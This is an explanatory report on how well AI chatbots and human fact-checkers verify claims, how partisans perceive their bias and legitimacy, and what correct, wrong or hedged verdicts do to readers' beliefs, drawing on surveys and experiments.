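| Test | What the testers asked about | When they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR and NewsGuard | 15 false stories, in 30 questions | Up to seven months after the stories appeared | About three-quarters of 180 answers were debunks |
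| Full Fact, trial | Claims it was checking, mostly pictures and videos | Just before it published | Major errors on 33 claims |
| Full Fact, trial | The same claims | After it published | Major errors on six claims |
| Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* | 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support | Every day for ten weeks | Accurate on many questions, sometimes out of date |
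| Caulfield | 82 photographs from X | Overnight | No error rate |

By July, other journalists had probably had time to write about most of NPR's stories. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that models begin to cite debunks and reliable reports once these appear online. Full Fact asked about each claim before publishing its own article, so nobody may yet have debunked it. The fall from 33 claims to six after publication fits this explanation, though other outlets may also have covered the claims by then. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong date for a London march after Full Fact had published the right one, and Grok still accepted an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest.

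Pictures are also harder for a chatbot to check than stories. A search can match the words in a false story about a monastery, but to expose a fake photograph, someone has to find the original or notice a flaw. Full Fact's error list doesn't include the claims that every system got right, so it can't show how much harder pictures are.

The questions in Full Fact's later benchmark had settled official answers, and none of the chatbots repeated the main falsehoods on its sensitive civic topics. But some gave an old policy or figure as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. Someone who trusted such an answer could lose a benefit they were entitled to.

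Caulfield's agent worked on pictures from X, the kind of material that caused trouble in Full Fact's trial. The published examples are much better than a typical chatbot reply. The agent could work all night and follow one lead to the next. The picture of Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that some AI image tools add, but the agent couldn't read it and had to rely on other clues. On a few photographs, Caulfield added the watermark check by hand in about 30 seconds. He told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence a second time usually improves the answer, which fits the idea that quick replies stop too early.

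Many of the agent's checks relied on earlier fact-checks of the same or similar pictures. Caulfield calls this normal, since human fact-checkers also spend much of their time finding old explanations.

### What would be lost with fewer fact-checks

The volunteers who write Community Notes also draw on the work of professional fact-checkers. In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) classified the links in 664,000 English notes that called a post misleading. At least 5 percent of them linked to a fact-check. The share was 7 percent among notes that raters found helpful and 1 percent among those they found unhelpful. An earlier count found only 1.2 percent, possibly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and treated newspapers' fact-checking teams as ordinary news.

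Maldita.es' *Faster and more useful* (2025) found that one in every 27 of X's Community Notes from 2024, across all languages, linked to an accredited fact-checker. Only X itself and Wikipedia were cited more often. According to heise online's *Fact checkers accelerate Community Notes on X*, notes that cited a fact-checker appeared 90 minutes earlier than others, and X showed 12 percent of them, compared with 8.3 percent of all notes. Maldita.es is itself a fact-checker and has an interest in this result. Note writers may also cite fact-checks mainly on plainly false claims, where raters would agree anyway.

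Roughly 95 percent of notes don't link to a fact-check. A note about an old photograph, for example, needs only the original. But Borenstein and colleagues found that notes linked to fact-checks more often on health, science and scams, and about twice as often when the post belonged to a wider conspiracy theory. Such claims take research that a volunteer can't easily do. When a post claimed that Thailand would void its contract for Pfizer's vaccine, an Associated Press fact-check had reported a denial from an official at the country's National Vaccine Institute, so the volunteer only had to find the article and quote the official.

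AI models also seem to benefit from existing fact-checks. In *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, Morgan Wack and other researchers tested four models on 63 fabrications from eight influence operations and got 2,268 responses. The models rejected 81 percent of the fabrications, repeated 3 percent as true and left the reader unsure about the other 16 percent. They rejected 93 percent of the stories that a certified fact-checker had debunked, compared with 76 percent of those that nobody had checked.

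That 17-point gap probably overstates what the fact-checks contributed, because fact-checkers choose prominent stories, which attract other reporting that models can also learn from. However, the models tended to echo the wording of published corrections that were available when they were trained, which suggests that the fact-checks themselves had some effect. Models also scored far higher when researchers gave them PolitiFact's summaries, but those summaries included the verdicts.

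If fact-checkers lose funding and publish less, AI systems will most likely give more answers that leave users unsure, since most responses rejected the story even when no fact-checker had covered it. Answers about new rumours would suffer most, particularly in languages with few other reliable sources. Without Factnameh, the Minab videos would have been much harder for Grok to judge.

AI systems can also lose access to existing fact-checks. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did. A search service that can't fetch a fact-check may have to answer from the rumour and what other sites have written about it.

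## Who sees the checker as biased, and who is accepted as a judge

A fact-checker can reach the right verdict on good evidence and still fail to persuade people who think fact-checkers favour the other side. Walker and Gottfried (2019), in *Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say fact-checkers tend to favor...*, report a Pew survey of Americans from early that year. Half of the respondents said that fact-checking by news outlets and other organisations dealt fairly with all sides, and 48 percent said that it tended to favour one side. Seventy percent of Republicans saw favouritism, compared with 47 percent of independents and 29 percent of Democrats.

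Fact-checkers still did better than the news media, which 72 percent of Americans thought one-sided. Most Democrats (57 percent) thought the media one-sided, but far fewer thought so of fact-checkers. Republicans also thought better of fact-checkers than of the media, which 89 percent of them considered one-sided, but the difference was smaller. The party gap was therefore wider for fact-checkers (41 points) than for the media (32 points).

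Newer polls ask about the media as a whole, and Republicans' answers depend heavily on the question. In Gallup's 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Trump sounds off on Kimmel, media credibility amid free speech criticism*, 8 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had a great or fair amount of trust in the media. In September 2026, half of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents told Pew Research Center they had at least some trust in information from national news organisations. Opinion can't have moved that far in a year, so the wording must explain most of the difference. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from that summer, 45 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats said media reporting was rarely or never based on fact. These polls suggest the party gap persists, but they can't show whether Pew's 70 percent would be higher or lower today.

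People outside the United States may have better reasons to suspect fact-checkers of bias. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026), a commentary on crises and conflicts, observes that fact-checking in polarised settings is often done within partisan or state-aligned organisations. People who say a government's fact-checkers favour one side in a war are probably right.

### Seeing hostility in a balanced report

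Some people would think fact-checkers biased even if they were perfectly fair. Partisans tend to see even-handed coverage as slanted against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. In the study that established it, Vallone, Ross and Lepper compared how pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers judged the same American television reports on the 1982 Beirut massacre. Each group thought that the reports were biased against its side and that the journalists were personally hostile. *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News* cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that found a moderate effect, stronger among people who cared more about the issue.

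Researchers usually offer three explanations. Partisans may read neutral passages as hostile, remember the hostile passages better, or believe that a fair report would give the other side's arguments less space. The last is a particular problem for fact-checkers, because a person who is sure that a politician lied will see a Half True rating as a favour to the politician, while the politician's supporters may see it as an insult.

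Who publishes a report also affects whether readers see it as biased. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) reports two experiments with about 800 Americans each, one on police conduct and one on Covid-19 rules. Partisans saw neutral coverage as biased when it came from an outlet on the other side, even after the researchers accounted for their existing opinions of that outlet. The source had little effect on whether participants would share the article.

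In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), participants rated openly partisan fact-checkers on a scale from 1 (biased towards liberals) to 7 (biased towards conservatives). Liberals rated the liberal checker 1.76, and conservatives rated it 1.40. Conservatives rated the conservative checker 6.21, and liberals rated it 6.39. Both groups recognised both checkers as partisan, but each saw slightly more bias in the opposing side's checker than that side did.

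People seem to see less bias in an article when they rate specific aspects of it with the text in front of them than when they rate the whole article without looking back at it. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, found this with 102 people who judged a newspaper article. Rating the whole article first also made them see more bias in the details. Pew asked a general question without showing people a fact-check, so some of the 70 percent might not call a particular fact-check unfair after reading it.

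But the hostile media effect can't explain the whole party gap, because it should make Democrats just as suspicious. Republicans may have heard more attacks on fact-checkers from their leaders. They may also have noticed that fact-checkers do rule against Republicans more often.

### Why Republicans get worse ratings

Fact-checkers don't seem to single out Republicans for checking, at least in Congress. *Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2024) found that they did not check Republican members more often than Democratic ones between 2018 and 2021. But Republicans tend to do worse when researchers or journalists judge what they post. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* found that, by one of its two measures, the proportion of links shared by Republican members of Congress that led to untrustworthy sites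 rose from 5.9 percent in 2016–2018 to 11.3 percent in 2020–2022, while the Democrats' proportion fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent. The pattern was different among politicians in the other countries studied, so the American figures are a poor guide to the political right elsewhere.

An obvious objection is that the journalists and academics who decide which sites are untrustworthy may lean left themselves. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Twitter had suspended conservatives more often, but conservatives had also shared far more links to low-quality sites. This held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did. A platform with neutral rules would therefore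 still punish conservatives more. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that "misinformation" is itself a contested label. The ratings also covered whole sites rather than individual stories, and a low-quality site can publish a true story.

Ordinary people can judge single articles too. Allen and colleagues asked 1,128 Americans to rate the headlines and opening sentences of the 207 articles that their three professionals had researched. The average rating from a group of about ten people, split evenly between those who leaned Democratic and Republican, matched the professionals' ratings roughly as well as the professionals matched one another. This is some evidence that the professionals' ratings weren't partisan. But participants who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the professionals more, which could mean that Democrats judged better or that the professionals shared their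 outlook.

Community Notes is a harder test, because X shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, analysed 218,382 English notes from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred the posters' parties mainly from the accounts they followed. Posts by Republicans drew 60 percent of the proposed notes and 70 percent of the notes that raters found helpful, 2.3 times as many as posts by Democrats. The gap was therefore wider among helpful notes than among proposed ones. If too many Democratic volunteers had caused the imbalance, the gap should have narrowed, because Republican raters would have blocked the unfair notes. Republicans also didn't post more than Democrats, who wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts containing the word "the".

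This is strong evidence, but bridging cancels partisanship only if both parties are about equally partisan. Suppose volunteers write 100 sound notes about each party, and raters always approve the notes about their opponents. If Republicans accept 60 of the notes about their own side and Democrats accept only 30, X will show twice as many notes on Republican posts, although both parties misled people equally often. Joe Biden's posts drew 1,011 proposed notes during the study, and only 13 were rated helpful. Most of the others may have been unfair, or Democrats may have rejected sound notes about their president. In simulations described in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), X's algorithm was highly sensitive to raters who marked down notes written by the other side.

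There is some evidence that the pool of raters does not lean left. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) found that citing a left-leaning source lowered a note's perceived helpfulness by 3.8 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for a right-leaning source.

The random sample of posts is also an imperfect baseline, because notes tend to go to widely seen posts. Democrats could write more posts overall while Republicans write more of the popular political ones. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that people who request notes disproportionately ask about Democrats' posts, while volunteers more often annotate Republicans' posts. The paper leaves open whether biased selection or a real difference in misinformation explains this. In *Request a Note* (2025), Republicans' posts were more likely to get notes even among posts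 that users had asked about, and the researchers found this hard to interpret.

Grok and Perplexity follow the same pattern, and Renault and colleagues found that users from both parties also asked the two bots more about Republicans' posts than about Democrats'. The bots' verdicts add less evidence than they seem to, because AI systems learn from professional fact-checks and cite them. The Republican-only panels are better evidence that liberal judges did not create the whole gap. Its true size is unknown, and measuring it would require raters from both parties to judge a random sample of political posts without knowing who wrote them.

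Equal numbers of "false" verdicts for each party would be a bad test of an AI model's fairness. If one party's popular posts are wrong more often, tuning the model to equalize the verdicts would make it less accurate. But unequal numbers don't prove that a model is fair either, and a company that answers every complaint by citing these studies would be assuming what its critics dispute.

### Accepting a decision you disagree with

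Like an adviser, an arbiter needs people to believe its verdicts, but it also needs the losers to accept its right to decide, which is called perceived legitimacy. *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators* (Martel, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,000 Americans, conducted between July and August 2023, about imaginary juries that decide whether posts on a platform such as Facebook are "harmfully misleading". Each participant judged 20 juries, supposing each time that they disagreed with a decision the jury had made. They answered five questions about each jury on a seven-point scale, including whether it was trustworthy, whether it was fair and whether it should have the authority to decide.

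Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims, scored 4.17. The table shows how far below them the alternatives scored. The juries had three members who did not talk to each other, and the laypeople had no special qualifications.

| Who decides | Points below domain experts |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 0.04 |
| Journalists | 0.45 |
| Laypeople, politically balanced | 0.56 |
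| Laypeople, nationally representative | 0.73 |
| Users of the platform | 1.02 |
| A computer algorithm | 1.20 |
| The head of the company | 1.39 |
| A coin flip | 1.39 |

The difference between fact-checkers' and domain experts' scores was not statistically significant. The scores are low partly because participants had to imagine losing, so comparing the judges is more informative than looking at each score alone. The algorithm's advantage over a coin flip was only about a seventh of the experts' advantage.

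Lay juries gained legitimacy when they had 30 members instead of three, when members had passed a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they discussed the case. Expanding a jury to 3,000 members did not increase its legitimacy further. With all three changes, nationally representative juries scored 4.21 for legitimacy and politically balanced ones 4.15, about the same as domain experts who judged separately. Experts who discussed the case scored about 4.33. But when participants had to choose between two juries, they picked the best lay juries 67 to 68 percent of the time and experts who discussed the case 66 percent.

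Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did, though still above a basic lay jury. Republicans preferred the best lay jury to the best expert panel, Democrats preferred the experts, and independents rated the two about equally. Republicans also thought better of lay jurors who had passed the knowledge test, so they were not objecting to knowledge, and Martel and colleagues suspect that their doubts concern who the experts are. Meta's decision to replace fact-checkers with users may have pleased Republicans less than expected, because survey respondents rated ordinary platform users much lower than fact-checkers, and even Republicans ranked fact-checkers second among the basic juries.

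The result for the algorithm is harder to apply to today's AI systems. Participants read about the human juries' size, qualifications and discussion, but for the algorithm all three were "not applicable". They learned nothing about how it worked or how often it was right. They also answered in the summer of 2023, when few people used chatbots to check claims. Many may have been thinking of the software that ranks posts on Facebook, which can't explain a decision or respond to an objection.

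The survey also showed participants no actual decisions, so it didn't test how they would react to a ruling on a post they cared about. Participants judged an arbiter that labels other people's posts, and someone who objects to an algorithm in that role may be happy to ask a chatbot for advice.

In 2023, Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated the legitimacy of an anonymous algorithm about equally low, whereas their ratings of experts differed by party.

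### Which way AI models seem to lean

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, put 30 political questions to 24 AI models and collected 180,126 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. One such answer was a Chinese model's argument for abolishing the death penalty, which did not mention victims' families or deterrence.

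Many Democrats thought the answers favoured their own side. Hostile media perception can't easily explain this, because it should lead Democrats to see neutral answers as slanted to the right. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, so partisanship still affected how large it looked.

OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which respondents saw as close to neutral. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second. When the researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok was the most left-leaning and Google's Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable tilt, according to Hall's *AI's Political Architecture*. Yet the people who ask Grok to check facts lean Republican. They may be going by Musk's reputation, or may care more about whether Grok can spot a fake video than about its views on policy.

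The questions in the study were mainly about values, such as whether to keep the death penalty. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall stress that facts can't settle these questions, and they don't think respondents were mistaking facts for bias. The results therefore can't show whether people would see the same tilt in a model's verdict on an unemployment figure. Hall suspects that people might also see a blunt statement of facts as biased, and planned to test this.

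When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence, respondents saw less slant, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using them. Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. This is encouraging for companies that want one model for everybody, but the same instruction could make a model a worse fact-checker. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it said that was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer. A model that hedges on whether a false claim is false might inform fewer people, even if more people like its answers.

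How biased a model looks also depends on how researchers question it. In 2026 the Washington Post reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers to political questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment and removed its restrictions one at a time.

| Conditions for GPT-5.5 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
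|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, as the Post reported | 80% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% |
| Also without questions on fringe positions | 15.8% |

For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 43.3 percent to zero. The fringe questions included whether America should conquer new territory for its resources, which most Republicans would not say yes to. But mentioning both sides is an easy test to pass. Under a stricter one, 72.6 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5 percent of Claude's still showed at least some preference for the left. AI models did most of this scoring, with some checks by hand, and Hall reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. Even so, the critique and the survey both find a moderate tilt on questions of value.

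### A machine's word against a person's

In AP-NORC's 2026 poll of 1,036 American adults, only 9 percent said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if an AI bot or agent had verified it. The figure was 17 percent for verification by the media, 39 percent for information from a non-partisan source and 49 percent for verification by scientists. Eleven percent said the same of information that most people think is true. Chatbots were also the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government.

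They were less harsh when asked how often AI gets things right. Sixteen percent said results from AI chat programs are always or often based on fact, close to the 18 percent who said so of media reporting. Only 4 percent would turn to a chatbot first to check election news, while 37 percent would start with an internet search. Search engines now often put an AI summary at the top of the page, so some of those people will read an AI system's verdict without having asked for one.

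In a September 2026 survey for *Fact-check?*, 1,000 American adults estimated how often Grok judges a claim true when someone asks it to check one. The median answer was between 45 and 54 percent, which is about right. People who think human fact-checkers exist to find fault with their side may more readily accept a checker that often judges claims true, though the survey did not test this.

Naming the AI system can bring back a partisan split. Renault and colleagues showed fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity to 1,592 Americans. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's fact-checks when they knew Grok had written them, but naming Perplexity caused no such split. An accusation of bias may also weaken a chatbot's influence, whether or not it is true. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot became less persuasive when Republicans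 were warned that chatbots learn from left-leaning media and Democrats were warned that they learn from cable news and conservative websites. Both warnings concerned the same kind of system. By contrast, He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found that a chatbot's influence on trust in false headlines did not depend on whether people thought it shared their politics.

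Republicans may even accept correction from AI more readily than from other sources. The LSE USAPP blog post *AI fact checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025) describes an experiment in which Isolde Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans simulated posts endorsing real statements by President Trump, most of them false, with different kinds of fact-check. AI fact-checks may have reduced engagement the most. Martel's respondents ranked the algorithm far below human experts, but they were deciding who should have authority over posts, while Hegemann's participants were only deciding whether to engage with them.

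Hall suggests that companies could offer models with different political outlooks, so that no one company imposes its values on everybody. Each user could then consult a checker they trust. But Hall also worries that people would choose the model that confirms what they already believe. And a platform deciding whether to label a post would still need a single verdict, which users of the other models might reject.

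## What a verdict does to belief, right or wrong

People who deny a fact-checker's right to judge can still change their beliefs after reading the verdict. Researchers have tested this many times with human fact-checks, which were nearly always right, and less often with chatbots, which were sometimes wrong.

### How much accurate fact-checks change

Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Fact-Checking*, pooled 30 studies of political fact-checks with 20,963 participants and found a modest average improvement in the accuracy of beliefs, 0.29 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, an average person who has read a fact-check holds a more accurate belief than about 61 percent of people who haven't.

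The effect was weaker when fact-checks used "truth scales", such as PolitiFact's, or refuted only part of a claim. One possible reason is that a supporter who sees Half True can hold on to the true half. The weaker effect is a problem for Adair's defence of ratings as a service to busy readers. *Fact-Checking* also found that participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge substantially reduced the effect.

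Fact-checks also help outside the United States. Porter and Wood ran simultaneous experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. The effects of simple warnings may fade sooner. In a study cited by He and colleagues, warnings helped briefly before partisan bias returned.

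Fact-checks may sway undecided people most easily. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?* surveyed young people in China about a false story before and after they saw a fact-check. The share who disbelieved the story rose from 43.1 to 65.4 percent. Two-thirds of that rise matched a fall in the share who were unsure, and the rest matched a fall in the share who believed the story, from 25.1 to 17.7 percent. People who saw no fact-check hardly changed their answers, but the two groups differed from the start, when only 18.7 percent of those who saw no fact-check disbelieved the story.

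Corrections may not backfire as researchers once feared. In 2010 Nyhan and Reifler reported that correcting George W. Bush's claims about weapons in Iraq had strengthened strong conservatives' belief in them. Later studies failed to reproduce the result, as Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) note in *The Implied Truth Effect*.

### Labels and the people who distrust them

On social media, most people see a short warning label instead of a fact-check article. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants. Some participants saw true and false posts without labels, and others saw similar posts with warnings on most of the false ones.

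The labels reduced belief in false posts by 27.6 percent and willingness to share them by 24.7 percent. These are relative reductions, so if 40 in 100 people would believe a false post without a label, about 29 would believe it with one. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, belief fell by 12.9 percent and willingness to share by 16.7 percent, according to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works*.

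The magazine The Psychologist reports two explanations from the researchers. People may believe a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or they may worry about their reputation if they share something with a warning on it. Distrust weakened the effect on sharing less than the effect on belief, which fits the second explanation, because people can protect their reputation without changing their minds.

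Platform data look even better but are harder to interpret. Maldita.es cites a Meta report that at least 53 percent of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share false content cancelled when they saw a fact-checker's warning. Some would probably have cancelled anyway, and without a comparison group, we can't tell how many.

### Posts without a label

Labelling some false posts can make unlabelled ones look more believable, which Pennycook and colleagues call the implied truth effect. A reader who sees no warning can't tell whether fact-checkers approved the post or never looked at it. The researchers used a model based on Bayes' rule to show that even a rational reader should trust such a post somewhat more.

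In a simplified version, fact-checkers make no mistakes and label only false posts. Let p be the reader's initial estimate that a post is true, and c the chance that a false post gets a label. Then:

probability that an unlabelled post is true = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If the reader starts at 50 percent, the result depends on how many false posts they think fact-checkers catch.

| Share of false posts that get a label | Belief in an unlabelled post |
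|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |

Readers are right to trust unlabelled posts more as a group, because fact-checkers have already labelled some of the false posts. But the false posts that fact-checkers missed get the same extra trust, and readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers catch will trust all the unlabelled posts too much.

Pennycook and colleagues tested the idea on 5,271 Americans, who rated 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average accuracy rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while the rating of false headlines without a warning rose to 0.229. This implied truth effect was small, but about a third as large as the effect of the warning. When asked, 21.5 percent of participants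 thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines.

In a second experiment, researchers put a red "FALSE" stamp on some false headlines and asked 1,568 people who shared political content online whether they would consider sharing each headline. The stamp cut sharing of false headlines from 29.8 to 16.1 percent, but sharing of unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2 percent. The researchers had stamped three-quarters of the false headlines, so sharing of false headlines still fell overall, to about 21 percent. If both effects stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of the false headlines would have increased overall sharing of them. The effects would probably be smaller in practice, since people who know that few posts get checked have less reason to trust unlabelled ones.

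When the researchers also stamped three-quarters of the true headlines "TRUE", the implied truth effect disappeared and even slightly reversed. Participants then knew that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. Human fact-checkers seldom publish such confirmations and X displays none. An AI system could easily supply them, as Grok already does, but only people who see its reply benefit.

### When the label is wrong

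A false warning can make people doubt accurate news. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. They first studied it in eyewitness memory, where people warned about errors in a description of an event also rejected correct details.

Horne and Nevo (2025), in *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, put mistaken labels on news headlines in three experiments with 1,313 participants, and people relied on the labels anyway. Horne and Nevo argue that this habit is sensible when humans issue the labels and most labels are correct. If so, people may also rely on labels from an AI system that makes more mistakes, since the labels themselves would not show that they are less reliable.

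Even accurate warnings can make people too suspicious. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested six ways of countering misinformation on 2,008 Americans. Five reduced belief in false statements, but some also increased doubt about true ones. One lowered belief in false statements by 0.14 points and raised doubt about true ones by 0.13, offsetting most of the benefit.

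This side effect matters because people are already worse at recognising true news than false news, as Pfänder and Altay (2025) found in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*.

### ChatGPT's checks in an early experiment

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how a chatbot's fact-checks affect readers. It used ChatGPT 3.5, which couldn't search the web and is now several generations old. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human ones, some saw ChatGPT's, and some could click to reveal ChatGPT's.

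The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT's checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could easily have been chance. When people chose whether to see ChatGPT's checks, discernment changed by only 0.3 points.

These averages hide how people reacted to particular answers.

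| Headline | ChatGPT's answer | Headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.1 points |

ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reused the data, puts its accuracy at 52 percent by counting "unsure" as wrong. The experiment provides little evidence about whether people prefer human verdicts to machine verdicts, because it compared professional fact-checks with an inaccurate system and didn't tell participants that humans had written the professional ones.

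People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks opened them for about half of the headlines. Those who opened a fact-check were more likely to believe a false headline than those who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled it false. This doesn't prove that the fact-checks misled them, because people who opened them may already have been more inclined to believe the headlines.

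### Chatbots that could search

Newer chatbots have a larger effect. In a preregistered experiment, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants split by party when Grok was named, so part of its influence depends on what people think of Grok, regardless of the answer's quality.

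He and colleagues let participants talk to the chatbot instead of showing them a finished text. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one leaning left and one leaning right. Each searched only news outlets from its own side, such as The Guardian or Fox News, and had instructions to express that side's principles. Both had to begin with a verdict of True, False or Unverifiable and, where possible, to cite a fact-checker such as Snopes.

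Participants first rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust again. In the first study, 412 people used a left-leaning chatbot for four headlines and a right-leaning one for the other four. In the second, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning one, and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

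The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. People resisted somewhat more when a chatbot called a false headline true, perhaps because the headline itself seemed doubtful, but their trust in it still rose.

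The chatbot's perceived politics made no difference for false headlines and surprisingly little for true ones. When a true headline favoured the other side, trust still rose, but by less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant.

These figures give a rough estimate of how accurate a chatbot must be to help more than it harms. Leaving aside "unverifiable" answers, a chatbot in the first study would raise average trust in true headlines only if it judged more than about 51 percent of them correctly. At that rate, the gain from correct verdicts (0.51 × 0.93) is about the same as the loss from wrong ones (0.49 × 0.96). ChatGPT 3.5 would have been below this threshold, since it called three true headlines true and four false. The chatbots in this study were well above it, judging between 80 and 91 percent of true headlines correctly.

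That estimate depends on wrong verdicts having the same effect on any headline, which the study can't establish. The researchers didn't assign errors at random, so the chatbots may have erred on odd or ambiguous headlines that people would have reconsidered anyway. Participants also rated each headline again minutes later, with the chatbot's answer in front of them, and some may have changed their rating because they thought they should.

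The chatbots were also probably more accurate than they would be in everyday use. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking sites and told the chatbots to consult such sites, so a debunk was usually available. An answer about a rumour that nobody has checked is more likely to be wrong, and the user may find it just as convincing.

### "Unsure" also changes minds

A checker that lacks evidence should say so, but doing so can still change what readers believe. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, seeing that ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline made people believe it more. In both of He and colleagues' studies, an "unverifiable" verdict lowered trust in false headlines but had no consistent effect on trust in true ones.

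The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened, which a reader could take as mild support. "Unverifiable" at the top of an answer sounds more like a warning. The increase in DeVerna and colleagues' study also came from only two headlines, so it may be peculiar to those headlines.

A company can't make a chatbot harmless just by telling it to hedge. Hedging may lower people's trust in a true story and raise their trust in a false one. Human fact-checkers face a similar problem with the Half True rating, but PolitiFact's readers can look up what the rating means.

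### Influence without trust

Few Americans in AP-NORC's poll expected AI verification to convince them that information was factual, but experiments suggest that a chatbot's mistakes could still harm people who don't trust it. Labels from human fact-checkers had about half their average effect on the beliefs of people who distrusted the fact-checkers, and politically hostile chatbots moved trust almost as much as friendly ones.

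Suppose half of a chatbot's readers distrust it, and a wrong answer moves them half as much as it moves the others. Their distrust would be enough to cause the company political trouble, but it would reduce the harm to the public from the error by only a quarter.

This is still an inference, because none of these experiments measured how wrong AI verdicts affect people who distrust AI. Feeling politically distant from a chatbot is different from doubting that chatbots are competent. The split over Grok also shows that some people discount a checker when they see its name. Earlier evidence on labels is mixed. According to *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), one study found that labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from news media, the public or AI did. But He and colleagues report that Horne's own experiments found AI labels significantly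 more effective than other labels among people with low trust in news organisations. Those people might therefore be the most exposed to an AI system's errors.

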